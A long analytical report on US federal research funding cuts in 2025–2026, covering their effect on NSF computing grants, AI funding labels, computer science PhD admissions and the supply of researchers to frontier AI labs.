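A(S) is the rate at which money comes in, and the −1 is the rate at which the group spends it. The most important term is ν, the professor's success in winning outside grants. K is the funding level at which a professor starts to run short of time to win and supervise more, and C is steady support from the university. The constants λ and ε set how much of the growth rate is fixed and how much declines as the group grows.

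With Brown's standard values and no random noise, funding settles at about $325,000 a year when ν is 0.8 and about $162,000 when ν is 0.6. A professor who becomes a quarter less successful at winning grants therefore ends up with about half the money. With the noise included, the model produces a spread of funding much like Boston University's, with many small groups and a few huge ones.

Brown then applied the model to 146 engineering schools at research-intensive universities, assuming that funding at each has the same general pattern as in Boston University's engineering college. Before the cut, 26 of them had at least half their professors below $100,000. After it, the number depends on how the loss spreads:

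- It rises to 69 if every school loses 40 percent and professors become less successful at winning grants.
- It rises to only 36 if every school loses 40 percent but the model represents this as a fall in professors' capacity, K.
- It rises to 82 if the best-funded school loses only 20 percent and poorer schools lose more.

Brown's abstract gives the first result as a rise "from 26 to 47 percent", but 26 is the number of schools. The correct rise is from 18 to 47 percent of schools. The range from 36 to 82 also shows how much depends on assumptions that nobody has tested against a real cut of this size.

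Brown expects the worst damage in doctoral programmes, because some departments would have too few active researchers to supervise students and judge new colleagues. Even temporary cuts could then have lasting effects, since a department that closes its doctoral programme cannot quickly reopen it when the money returns. The model calculates where funding would settle, but not how long that would take.

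The estimate applies to computing only loosely. Brown gives no separate figures for the field, and computing departments can pay for teaching assistantships with income from master's students. The threshold also means different things within computing, because theorists can keep publishing on much less money than groups that train models.

More importantly, the schools' averages include money from companies, states and the universities themselves, and Brown applies a 40 percent cut to all of it. Federal money pays for 66 percent of university computing research, so a 40 percent federal cut would reduce the total by about 26 percent if other funding stayed the same.

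Congress also rejected the proposed cut. NSF obligated 23 percent less in FY2026 than in FY2025. It provides about 35 percent of the federal money that universities spend on computing research. If NSF's computing money fell by the same share as the rest of its budget and other agencies' funding held steady, the field would lose about 8 percent of its new federal money in such a year, a fifth of the reduction that Brown modelled.

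## The view that the money is being redirected to better use

The Trump administration disputes that fewer grants mean less science. Its officials argue that the old system spread money over too many small, slow and cautious projects, and that larger awards, new kinds of research team and a focus on AI and quantum science will achieve more. Decent evidence supports some of these reforms, and researchers outside government favoured several of them before the administration did. But the budget requests would cut far more than the reforms require, and they protect AI funding only in comparison with FY2024.

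### What the administration argues

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, makes the fullest case for this view in *Science* (2026), a report to the president. American companies now spend about $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times as much as government and higher education combined, and a growing share of it goes to basic research. Kratsios still wants the government to pay for research that the private sector neglects, but he thinks it should do so differently, because federal agencies send most of their money to one kind of recipient, professors with university laboratories.

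Kratsios complains that researchers in that system spend nearly half of their federally funded research time on paperwork, that some grants take up to 20 months to arrive, and that the average age of lead researchers on NIH grants rose from 39 in 1980 to 51 in 2008. He says review panels look for consensus, so they tend to pick the proposals that nobody dislikes. He also objects to the number of grants concerned with diversity, which he puts at more than a quarter of new NSF awards by 2024. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request* page gives the diversity grants as a reason for the cuts, along with "a constrained fiscal environment."

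Kratsios defended the changes before the House Science Committee on 22 July 2026. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that he told members there had been a "real decline" in grants aimed at groundbreaking ideas and that NSF must be "more deliberative" about what it funds. When members asked about the nearly $1 billion in grants that NSF was holding up, he said he did not know the details.

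That September, NSF's acting head, Brian Stone (2026), set out a plan based on this argument in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*. NSF will offer more awards of five years or longer, along with small, quick grants that require applications of only a few pages. It will try "golden tickets", which let one reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Stone is warmer towards universities than Kratsios is. He calls their laboratories indispensable and writes that new kinds of organization will "complement, not replace" existing ones.

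Some money has followed. In August, NSF opened 12 calls for foundational research worth more than $1.5 billion, about a fifth of its annual research account. The agency clearly still intends to fund ordinary research, but the calls opened six weeks before the end of the fiscal year, too late to make up for that year's missing awards.

### How good the evidence is

The best evidence for longer and freer grants comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder that gives selected biomedical researchers roughly $10 million over seven years, asks for little reporting and tolerates early failure. Kratsios cites a study which found that the institute's researchers produced high-impact papers at nearly double the rate of similarly accomplished scientists on federal grants.

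They also had far more money. Ten million dollars over seven years is about $1.4 million a year, compared with about $250,000 for the standard NIH grant. The study is good evidence that excellent researchers do more with generous, long-term funding, but it does not show that science as a whole gains when an agency provides that funding by turning other researchers away.

Kratsios's evidence that science has slowed comes mostly from medicine, farming and computer chips. For example, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research has fallen about eighty-fold since 1950. AI has had no such slowdown, so this argument applies poorly to it. In a more relevant argument about teams, he points out that the transformer came from a corporate laboratory, where permanent staff could work together on engineering problems that would be hard to fit into a series of dissertations.

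The Air Force's grants for reinforcement learning, which came with few demands, also support part of the case for reform. But that money went to a university laboratory, where Sutton was Barto's doctoral student.

### Where outside reformers part from the administration

Private foundations tried several of these ideas first. A Danish foundation experimented with golden tickets, and philanthropists paid for the first focused research organizations, which are non-profit teams that work on one technical obstacle and then disband. NSF says think tanks and specialists in metascience, the study of how science works, helped inform the design of its own version.

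Someone can want NSF to choose projects differently and still oppose a smaller NSF. The economist Pierre Azoulay is an example. He co-wrote the Howard Hughes study, and Stone's letter cites another of his papers, on whether peer review can identify risky projects. In *What if NIH had been 40% smaller?* (2025), Azoulay and three colleagues found that more than half of the recently approved drugs they examined had patents citing research from grants a smaller NIH might not have made.

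The two sides also disagree about who should make funding decisions. A golden ticket moves power from a committee to a single scientist, while OMB's proposed grants rule would move it to political appointees. Kratsios argues that elected officials should set priorities and scientists should design the research. At the July hearing, Democrats asked whether his office was already overriding NSF's award decisions, and he denied that it reviewed individual grants (McKenzie, 2026, *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up*).

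The FY2027 budget request is harder to reconcile with the reforms. Kratsios warns that when an agency can fund only one proposal in ten, "the noise begins to drown out the signal" in peer review, but under the request NSF would fund 7 percent of proposals.

Larger grants explain little of the proposed drop in the number of NSF grants. Zhang (2026), in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF*, reports that NSF would make 2,100 research grants in FY2027, down from 5,800 in FY2025, and that the average grant would be 14 percent larger. The increase in size would account for only about 700 of the 3,700 grants lost, and the smaller budget for the rest. The Ecological Society of America (2026) reports that the number of people NSF supports, including students and teachers, would fall from over 305,000 to around 94,000.

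"Redirected" describes FY2026 more fairly than it describes the two budget requests. In FY2026, Congress kept the research account level and NSF moved money between directorates. Under the requests, most of the money cut would leave science funding altogether.

### Whether AI is protected

According to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025), the FY2026 request kept funding for AI and quantum science at the previous year's level. The request would also have cut the budget of CISE, NSF's computing directorate, by 65 percent. Both are possible because NSF staff apply the "AI" label to spending in every directorate. An AI project in biology counts towards the AI total, while a CISE grant on operating systems or the theory of algorithms generally does not.

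The *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* chapter of NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* breaks down AI funding by directorate. Comparing those figures with the directorate budgets in the same request shows how funding for the rest of computing would have changed.

| | FY2024 | FY2026 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in CISE | $342m | $285m | −17% |
| AI in the rest of NSF | $293m | $371m | +26% |
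| **All AI at NSF** | **$636m** | **$655m** | **+3%** |
| CISE, everything except AI | $647m | $62m | −90% |
| **All of CISE** | **$989m** | **$346m** | **−65%** |

AI spending would have grown fastest in the directorates that mostly use AI rather than develop it. It would have risen from $20 million to $50 million in biology and from $2 million to $24 million in geosciences. Within CISE, AI's share of the budget would have risen from about a third to more than four fifths, leaving very little for networks, security, theory and shared supercomputers.

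The 90 percent figure is probably too high in practice, because the AI label is loosely defined. NSF notes that its AI spending can overlap with other topics, and a professor who designs faster chips could describe the work as AI. But this also means NSF can keep its AI total steady partly by relabelling projects.

The comparison with FY2024 soon went out of date. NSF had no FY2025 figure when it prepared the FY2026 request, but Zhang later reported that the FY2027 request would cut AI funding by 32 percent from its FY2025 level, which implies that the FY2025 total was about $960 million.

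| Fiscal year | NSF funding labelled as AI |
|---|---|
| FY2024 | $636m |
| FY2025 | about $960m (calculated from the 32 percent cut) |
| FY2026 | $655m requested; no later estimate in the FY2027 request |
| FY2027 | $655m requested |

The administration requested the same $655 million twice. That is about a third less than in FY2025 and 3 percent more than in FY2024, an increase smaller than inflation. NSF's research account did not grow between FY2024 and FY2025, so the roughly $325 million added in FY2025 must have come from other subjects or from a broader use of the label.

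AI would still do better than most of NSF under the FY2027 request, which would cut quantum science by 37 percent, biotechnology by 40 percent, CISE by 63 percent and advanced manufacturing and materials by 70 percent. NSF has also appointed separate scientific leaders for AI and quantum science who work across directorates, according to NSF's *NSB OMB February 2026 briefing* (2026), so those leaders now have a reason to defend the totals for their fields.

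Outside NSF, the administration wants to raise AI spending at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, from $56 million to $73 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Most of the increase would go to a centre that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and other weaknesses.

### Using AI for science and improving AI

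Budgets include two kinds of work under AI. One is using AI to do science, as when a chemist trains a model to predict which molecules will make good batteries. The other is improving AI, as when a computer scientist finds a way to train any model with half the computing power. Only the second bears directly on how fast AI itself advances.

In July 2026, the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science. Kovac reports that the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies and will pay for research awards, scientific datasets and research facilities. The pledge therefore mostly redirects existing budgets, which the administration wants to reduce overall.

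The pledge gives a budget to the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The mission's goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade by having the Energy Department connect the government's supercomputers, laboratories, data and AI models in one system. Congress had already provided $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI, and NSF has announced $83 million for data systems.

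The two kinds of research overlap. The Energy Department has set up a consortium to build scientific AI models, and methods invented for one science can be useful elsewhere. A student who applies machine learning to chemistry also learns skills that a frontier lab might want. NSF has put $100 million into a coordinating hub and five AI research institutes, whose subjects range from materials discovery to how people work with AI. It still lists machine learning, language technology, robustness and efficient hardware among the AI research it supports.

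Even so, the balance is moving from research on AI towards its use. The FY2026 request would have cut CISE's share of NSF's AI funding from 54 to 43 percent. That share is only a rough measure of research on AI, since mathematicians and engineers outside CISE also work on AI methods. If the Genesis Mission succeeds, it could greatly speed up medicine or materials science without replacing the AI research that a smaller CISE would no longer fund.

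### How X-Labs work

X-Labs are NSF's version of the focused research organization, meant for problems too large for one professor's group and too unprofitable for a company. Kratsios's example is mapping the brain circuits behind reward and motivation in small mammals, which he thinks could also guide the design of more robust AI.

NSF announced the X-Labs initiative in May 2026 and plans to spend $1.5 billion on it over ten years. Selected teams first receive up to $1.5 million for nine months of planning, starting in December. NSF then gives some of them $10 million to $50 million a year for 24 to 36 months, with senior staff working full-time, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. The contracts tie payment to technical milestones and let teams control their staffing, partnerships and intellectual property,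 Executive Gov reports.

The first two topics are scientific instruments for sensing and imaging, and components that link quantum systems. The first includes AI-driven imaging, but neither is about improving AI. NSF plans to add more topics.

The programme's $1.5 billion over ten years comes to $150 million a year if spread evenly. That is about 2 percent of NSF's research account and enough to fund between 3 and 15 teams at a time. It is too small to explain why NSF made thousands fewer awards. NSF could expand the programme, and the research money it withheld in FY2026 would cover at least two thirds of the $1.5 billion.

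### Whether such teams would train PhD students

Kratsios thinks that staffing university laboratories with graduate students and postdocs works well for training the next generation but poorly for large projects, because they leave just as they become experienced. Focused research organizations hire professional scientists and engineers instead.

The contracts would suit students badly in other ways too. A contract of two or three years covers about half of a computing PhD, and a team that has to reach a milestone to get paid has little reason to let a beginner spend six months on an idea that might fail. X-Labs control their own hiring, so some may take students from a nearby university, but the university would still have to enrol them and award the degree.

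The direct loss would be small at the planned scale. If X-Labs trained nobody and computing lost its usual share of the $150 million, roughly 14 percent, about 60 of the 2,653 computing PhD students who rely mainly on NSF would lose their support. This estimate assumes NSF's usual ratio of students to dollars. The effect would be serious only if NSF moved a large part of its ordinary grant budget into contracts like these.

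Stone's plan would address this by funding training separately from research. Kratsios likewise recommends expanding the GRFP. That could work, and students might prefer it. But research assistantships support more than three times as many computing PhD students as fellowships do, so fellowships would have to grow several-fold to replace them. The FY2027 request would cut the GRFP by 43 percent, to $247 million. NSF hopes companies will help pay for fellows, who would in return do apprenticeships on research the companies sponsor.

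## Whether AI PhD training has shrunk, and why

The number of students starting a computer science PhD fell by about 15 percent in autumn 2025, and major research universities made fewer PhD offers again for autumn 2026. Federal cuts probably explain a modest part of the 2025 decline and more of the drop in offers for 2026. The best counts cover computer science as a whole, where AI and machine learning are the most common specialties among new PhD graduates.

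### What departments reported for 2025

The Computing Research Association (CRA) received responses from 141 departments in the United States and Canada for the 2025 edition of its annual Taulbee Survey. Because the respondents change from year to year, CRA measures doctoral trends using only the 63 departments that reported every year from 2020 to 2025. Most of these departments are at large research universities.

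These 63 departments enrolled 1,446 new computer science PhD students in autumn 2025, 15 percent fewer than in 2024, according to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*. But they awarded 1,351 computer science doctorates, a record and 16 percent more than the year before. Applications rose from about 19,900 in 2022 to 35,500 in 2025.

The decline extends beyond the 63. The Computing Research Association also compared 119 departments that reported new doctoral students in both 2024 and 2025, counting computer engineering and information science as well. Their intake fell 12.8 percent, from 3,419 to 2,982.

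Total enrolment grew by 5 percent in the steady group, to a record 10,056, but fell by 2.2 percent in the wider group. The steady group's growth is hard to reconcile with its other figures. If 1,446 students joined and 1,351 graduated, enrolment could have risen by at most 95, even if nobody dropped out, but the reported increase is about 480. Some departments may have moved master's students into PhD programmes or changed how they count students. Computing enrolment had probably levelled off by 2025, much as it had across the sciences, where doctoral enrolment rose by 0.9 percent, according to NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026).

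Research spending from outside sources rose in 2025, but the biggest spenders drove the increase. Among 57 American departments with a full record, the Computing Research Association found that median spending rose by 16.1 percent, to $10.0 million. Spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 25th percentile hardly changed, which means a small cut after inflation.

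### Why doctorates rose while the intake fell

These figures reflect decisions made in different years. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers degrees from the 2024–25 academic year and new students from autumn 2025, but each degree also depends on an admission several years earlier.

| Measure | Change | Decisions it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorates awarded | +16% in a year | Admissions around 2019 |
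| Research spending | +16% in a year | Grants awarded over several earlier years |
| Applications | +78% since 2022 | Students' plans in late 2024 |
| New PhD students | −15% in a year | Offers in early 2025 |

CRA attributes the record number of doctorates to large intakes between 2020 and 2022, but that can be only part of the explanation. The steady group took in only about 1,230 students in 2020, and most of the 1,714 who started in the peak year of 2021 will finish in 2026 or 2027, because the median time to a doctorate is 5.6 years. So the peak in doctorates may still be to come. Departments awarded an average of 20 doctorates each in 2025, and those that forecast the next year's total expect an average of 23, though some departments answered only one of the two questions.

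The intake was still about 1,700 in 2024, so the supply of new doctorates should stay steady until around 2030. Most students who started in 2025 will finish in about 2031, so the Computing Research Association expects fewer doctorates in the early 2030s. Until then, a lab that looked only at the number of graduates on the market would not see the drop in intake.

Research spending lags too. In 2025 departments were mostly spending money that agencies had awarded before the slowdown, so most of the effect of the 43 percent fall in NSF's computing awards will come later.

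### What explains the decline in 2025

The timing makes it less likely that the cuts were the main cause. Departments send most of their PhD offers between January and April. By April 2025 the White House had briefly frozen nearly all federal grants and NIH had announced its overhead cap, so departments had reason to worry. But NSF didn't begin its mass grant terminations until 18 April, and the request to cut its budget by more than half came on 2 May, according to Zhang's *Funding Cuts Hit STEM Career Pipelines* (2025). Departments that reduced their 2025 intake because of federal policy were mostly acting on fears about their grants.

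Visa limits probably account for a large part of the decline. *美国博士新生骤降10%，特朗普动摇美国人才根基？* (周, 2026) reports, from NCSES data, that the number of new foreign PhD students across the sciences fell by 16.2 percent in 2025, compared with 4.4 percent for American citizens and permanent residents. About 70 percent of new computer science PhD students are foreign, so at those rates computing's intake would fall by about 13 percent, almost exactly what CRA's wider comparison found.

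The 4.4 percent drop among Americans roughly indicates the shortage of PhD places. If departments cut places for everyone at that rate, the shortage would explain about a third of computing's decline. It could explain more if departments short of money cut their foreign intake first, or less if computing departments protected their American intake better than other sciences did.

First-year graduate enrolment in physics fell by 7 to 9 percent in autumn 2025, or about 300 students, according to APS News' *Enrollment in US physics graduate programs declined in fall 2025* (2026), which drew on preliminary answers from 60 percent of departments. Departments that took fewer students most often blamed lost or uncertain federal funding, followed by restrictions from their own university. This is direct evidence that the funding turmoil reduced PhD admissions in at least one science. But physics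 lost fewer students than computing. If grants were the main cause in both fields, physics should have lost more, because its departments lack computing's income from master's students.

Computing departments also lost master's students. Total master's enrolment at 122 departments fell by 25 percent in a year, from 59,107 to 44,363. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) reports a 14 percent drop among all graduate students in computing nationally. Departments lost tuition that helps to pay for PhD students, and they needed fewer teaching assistants because they had fewer master's students to teach. This tuition and teaching work was supposed to protect computing from a cut in grants, but it was shrinking when the cuts arrived.

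Departments also had fewer professors to supervise PhD students. The departments whose staffing CRA tracks over time lost 6.6 percent of their assistant professors and 5.4 percent of their full professors. If each remaining professor took on as many students as before, these losses alone would reduce the intake by around 5 percent. The survey does not show why the professors left. Responding departments expect to hire more assistant professors next year.

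Some of the fall may be a return to normal after unusually large intakes. In the steady group, total PhD enrolment had grown by a quarter since 2020, so many professors presumably had full research groups and little room for newcomers. Even after the fall, the 2025 intake was 18 percent above that of 2020. The US Council of Graduate Schools (CGS, 2025) also found that the average intake of international graduate students was already lower in autumn 2024, before the cuts, probably partly because of declines in mathematics and computer science. However, that count mixes master's and PhD students, and PhD intake in the steady group was close to its peak that autumn. A gradual return to normal would not by itself produce a 15 percent drop in one year.

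### Whether places or applicants ran short

Applications suggest that companies are not hiring away people who would otherwise have started a PhD. Between 2022 and 2025, domestic applications to the steady group rose by 44 percent and international ones by 88 percent. The share of new doctorates going into industry was also almost the same in 2025 as in 2020, at around 61 percent, so the pull of company jobs had not obviously grown.

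Taken at face value, this means that departments had far more willing applicants than places. That is probably right, but the evidence has limits:

- Students apply mostly in December, so the 2025 applications show what they wanted before the administration took office.
- One person can apply to a dozen departments. If students worried about their chances send more applications each, the total rises without any more people wanting a PhD.
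- An applicant can receive an offer and turn it down, or accept it and never arrive. Departments in the 2025 survey made 5,955 offers and enrolled 3,140 new students. Without the same figures for 2024, it is impossible to tell whether they made fewer offers or fewer students took them up.

Data on offers would settle the last point, and for autumn 2026 some exist.

### The second decline, in autumn 2026

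The Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents leading research universities, collected admissions data from 55 of its members. These universities offered 15 percent fewer PhD places for autumn 2026 than for autumn 2025, Miller and Smith report in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*. International applications also fell, by 21 percent. Domestic applications rose by 3 percent, but universities still made fewer offers to Americans.

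At the AAU's public universities, domestic PhD applications rose by 2 percent while domestic offers fell by 13 percent, according to the University of Arizona, which was publicising its own success in avoiding the trend. This is the clearest evidence that places ran short, since neither weaker demand nor visa restrictions would explain the fall in domestic offers.

The figures cover all subjects, and computing could have done better or worse. Fields did differ. According to AIP, about as many physics and astronomy departments made more offers to American students for 2026 as made fewer, and a similar share made the same number. Other counts for autumn 2026 help little, because most combine master's and PhD students. *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026* (Alonso, 2026) reports that international graduate enrolment fell by 15 percent, but The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment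 Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) places the sharp decline in master's programmes.

Miller and Smith, both of the AAU, say the cuts in admissions follow directly from declining and unpredictable federal funding. They report that some universities now let a department admit a PhD student only if it has confirmed funding, federal or otherwise, to support one. They also say that students whose grants ended mid-project have had to change topic or adviser, which has delayed some degrees by more than a year. Universities often support these students in the meantime, and the students fill places that would otherwise have gone to new ones.

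So cautious budgeting is mostly how the cuts take effect, not a separate cause. Congress restored most of NSF's budget in January 2026, just as departments were deciding how many offers to make. But a one-year appropriation does little to secure support promised through 2032, especially when NSF is not spending the money.

### Universities that name federal funding

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has given the most specific account. *A message from President Kornbluth about funding and the talent pipeline*, from May 2026, reported that new graduate enrolments for the coming year were close to 20 percent below the 2024 level, and that MIT could have about 500 fewer graduate students in total. It attributed this to departments becoming cautious because funding was uncertain. Both figures exclude the business school, and the 20 percent also excludes one master's programme in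 computing. Neither figure is specific to PhD students or to computer science.

Kornbluth also said that federally funded research on campus and the number of new federal awards had both fallen by more than 20 percent in a year. Other sponsors had given more, but total sponsored research was still down 10 percent. She told staff that the budget Congress had passed was no reason to relax, because the money was not reaching MIT in the usual way.

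The federal tax on MIT's endowment returns has also risen, from 1.4 to 8 percent, and Kornbluth blamed it for most of the general pressure on the university's budget. According to *Re* (Darmofal, 2026), a letter from MIT's vice chancellor to the student newspaper, the tax also affects PhD places because it reduces the central budget, a major source of graduate stipends. Darmofal put the fall in federally funded research at 16 percent. So the fall in grants and the tax both reduced the number of PhD places at MIT, and nobody has published a way to separate their effects.

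The tax cannot explain the national pattern, because it applies only to private universities with very large endowments. The public universities that cut domestic offers by 13 percent do not pay it. One of them, the University of Virginia, confirmed in the summer of 2026 that its PhD programmes were getting smaller, and The Cavalier Daily's *Federal funding uncertainty sparks fewer admissions to University doctoral programs* (2026) gave federal funding as the cause. Fewer students were also applying there, so a shortage of places was not the only cause.

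University leaders have an incentive to blame Washington for decisions they might have made anyway because of their own finances. But that explanation fits the other evidence much better for 2026 than for 2025. By the spring of 2026, departments had seen a full year of terminations and delays, and NSF's new awards were running far below normal.

### The graduate fellowships

NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship Program (GRFP) has fluctuated more than any other part of the system. NSF planned about 2,300 new fellowships for 2025 but announced only 1,000 in April and another 500 in June. A year later it awarded a record 2,599, according to Scientific American's *NSF awards record number of coveted Ph.D. fellowships in surprise move*. *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year* (Zhang, 2026) reports that NSF plans 1,500 for 2027, the same total as in 2025 and in line with the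 president's budget request.

The 2026 total was a surprise partly because NSF had committed all three years of funding for the 2025 fellows at once. Grant Witness calculated that if NSF continued to do this, the $285 million available for FY2026 would pay for only about 1,100 new fellows. At $159,000 each, 2,599 full fellowships cost $413 million, so NSF must have returned to yearly instalments for many of them or found money elsewhere.

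NSF favoured AI and quantum science in its small 2025 round, according to an analysis by two former programme officers, Susan Brennan and Gisèle Muller-Parker. Their paper, *Selection Bias for Fields of Study in NSF’s 2025 GRFP Awards*, shows that the second batch of awards left out the life sciences entirely, although they had attracted the most applications. In earlier years, the number of awards in each field had mostly followed the number of applicants. NSF's acting head acknowledged "direct intervention" by White House science officials in the extra awards, according to Granted AI.

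Fellowships in AI and machine learning rose by 17 percent in 2026, to 103, which implies about 88 the year before. Awards in other fields grew much faster, so the share going to AI and machine learning fell from about 6 to 4 percent.

Since the 2026 competition, NSF has also excluded second-year graduate students, who had been eligible for decades. It published the new rules about two months late. Some students had withdrawn earlier applications, expecting to reapply in their second year, and lost their chance. NSF has kept the exclusion for 2027 and says it will continue to emphasise the administration's priorities. Applicants now have to compete before doing much graduate research, which probably favours those whose undergraduate universities offered good research opportunities.

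All this affects the supply of AI researchers less than the headlines suggest. Even in the record year, the 103 AI fellows equalled about 3 percent of one year's new PhD students in the CRA survey. Only citizens, nationals and permanent residents can hold the fellowship, which excludes most new computing PhD students. But each fellow brings money that lets a department spend less of its own, so the extra awards in 2026 probably saved some PhD places, which the planned cut in 2027 would remove.

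### What young scientists say they will do

Students already in training could also leave. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 916 PhD students and postdocs in biomedical laboratories, who were asked about their plans and how they had felt six months earlier. The share who expected to stay in academia fell from 66 to 44 percent, and the share likely to stay in the United States fell from 93 to 72 percent. People remember past feelings poorly, but the researchers could check the answers of about a quarter of the respondents, whom they had interviewed by phone before the end of 2024 (Agarwal, *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future*).

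The survey is good evidence of alarm in biomedicine but poor evidence about AI. Biomedical researchers depend heavily on NIH, which was the first agency to announce an overhead cap, a month before the survey. They also have fewer well-paid alternatives than AI researchers. Most important, a biologist who gives up on academia may stop doing research, whereas an AI researcher often continues the same kind of work at a company. If the cuts pushed more AI students out of universities, companies would have more people to hire in the short run, but universities would have fewer researchers to train the next generation.

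The jobs computing graduates took in 2025 fit that pattern. In CRA's steady group, the share of new American doctorates who went into academia fell from 40 to 33 percent, while industry's share rose from 55 to 61 percent. The 2024 figures were unusual, though, so the shift may be another return to normal. Across all responding American departments, 93 percent of new doctorates whose location is known took their first job in the United States, so there is no sign of an exodus. But departments did not know where 30 percent of the class had gone, and many graduates would have been looking for work before the worst of the cuts.

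A survey of physicists, *Existential dread* (Sundstrom, Olivant and Brewe, 2026), has similar limits. More than half of respondents at every career stage reported harm to their research, but the 96 graduate students and postdocs in the sample all came from one conference for women and gender minorities. Sundstrom and colleagues also note that AI is less exposed to cuts than much of physics.

### How many doctorates this could cost

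Departments in the 2025 survey awarded 1,909 computer science doctorates. If a 15 percent smaller intake leads to 15 percent fewer graduates, the loss would be about 286 doctorates a year. Among new American computing PhDs whose jobs are known, 61.7 percent went to industry. At that rate, companies would hire about 177 fewer PhDs a year.

The base figure includes 140 doctorates from Canadian departments. Without them, the loss would be 265 graduates, 164 of whom would have gone to industry. But only 95 departments reported computer science doctorates, compared with 128 that reported enrolments, so the true American total is higher than the survey's. Counting entrants gives a similar estimate. The 119 departments in the wider comparison enrolled 437 fewer new students in 2025 than in 2024, and if two thirds of them would have finished, the loss is about 290 graduates.

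The calculation includes the whole decline, whatever its cause. A cautious estimate of the effect of federal funding would count just the 4.4 percent fall among American students in 2025, on the assumption that only this part reflects a shortage of places. A pessimistic estimate would include another 15 percent fall in the computing intake in 2026, in line with the AAU's figures for all subjects, and attribute both declines to the cuts. The intake would then be 28 percent below its 2024 level.

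| Fall in intake since 2024 | Fewer doctorates a year | Of whom bound for industry |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4% (American students' rate in 2025) | 84 | 52 |
| 15% (CRA's steady group in 2025) | 286 | 177 |
| 28% (a second fall of 15% in 2026) | 530 | 327 |

For 2025 alone, the effect of the cuts is probably closer to the first row than the second. It is higher with 2026 included, because domestic offers at public universities fell by 13 percent that year. The bottom row overestimates the cuts' effect because it also counts all the foreign students who stayed away for other reasons.

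Each small entering class causes this loss once, five or six years later. If the intake recovered in 2027, the labs would have fewer graduates to hire from for two years in the early 2030s. If it stayed low, the shortage would last. Not all the missing graduates would have worked on AI, and "industry" includes every company that hires computer scientists, of which frontier labs are a small part.

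## Where frontier labs find their researchers

Frontier labs probably hire only 120 to 300 people a year straight from American computing PhD programmes. If the graduating class were 15 percent smaller and the loss fell evenly, the labs would hire roughly 18 to 45 fewer of these graduates a year. But the labs also compete for experienced researchers, many of whom earned PhDs years ago, so they depend on universities for more researchers than they hire straight from PhD programmes.

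### Degrees and backgrounds

About half of Anthropic's technical staff have PhDs, and about half had no machine learning experience before joining, according to *Shape how AI meets the world*, an Anthropic recruitment page meant to encourage people with unusual backgrounds to apply. The page does not define "technical staff", and the two groups may overlap. If many of the PhD holders trained in physics or mathematics, Anthropic could employ few people with machine learning doctorates and still rely heavily on publicly funded training.

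About 25 percent of AI specialists at labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic took their first degree outside the United States, and under 1 percent took it in the European Union, according to an analysis in Fortune (2025). The 25 percent share is roughly what one would expect from Anthropic's figure. *America's Self-Inflicted Brain Drain* reports that 59 percent of AI PhD graduates working in American industry are international students. If half of a lab's specialists had PhDs and 59 percent of those came from abroad, PhDs from abroad would make up about 30 percent of the lab's specialists, and some of them would have taken their first degree in America.

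People who publish research are more likely to come from abroad. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a Paulson Institute study in which 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. The study sampled authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but the labs also employ many engineers who seldom publish.

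*OpenAI talent pipelines flow from universities* (Sánchez Baquedano, 2025) uses a commercial database to rank universities by how many OpenAI staff they supply. The top ten are all American, with Stanford and the University of California at the top. The ranking does not separate PhDs from first degrees, and it seems to count the University of California's ten campuses as one university.

Citation counts give a rough idea of how established OpenAI's researchers are. The safety report on OpenAI's o1 model lists 265 authors, and Stanford HAI found that they had an average of 4,403 citations but a median of only 338. A few heavily cited researchers evidently raised the average, while many of their colleagues had short publication records. They could be recent graduates, or engineers who have worked for years without publishing.

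None of these counts includes the year people finished their degrees, so they cannot show whether the labs have come to rely more or less on new graduates since 2023.

### How the labs have grown

The largest count of research staff comes from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies in August 2026. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, by Zeki's count, this workforce has grown since 2022 by an average of 23 percent a year across the sector, 27 percent at Google DeepMind, 97 percent at OpenAI and 152 percent at Anthropic. If OpenAI and Anthropic grew at their average rates over the past year, at least half of their researchers and engineers joined during that year.

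Frontier labs hire many of their researchers from other labs. Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the past year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Google DeepMind now hires about two people for each one who leaves, down from 12 in 2023. The labs are competing for people with experience training the largest models, which new graduates rarely have because universities cannot afford such training runs.

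Zeki's count leaves out managers and executives and may miss people with little public information about them. Nolan also gives no breakdown by degree.

Epoch AI found that research accounts for only 12 percent of recent job openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Over the past year, the share of jobs helping customers adopt AI rose from 5 to 11 percent at Anthropic and from 11 to 17 percent at OpenAI. The research shares somewhat understate the demand for researchers, since Anthropic says its engineers do a lot of research. Still, a lab's need for new PhDs may not grow as fast as its total staff.

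### Where new doctorates go

The Computing Research Association asked departments where their 2025 graduates went. The answers cover computer science, computer engineering and information science at American universities.

| First job of new American computing PhDs, 2025 | Number | Share of known |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 935 | 61.7% |
| Academia | 488 | 32.2% |
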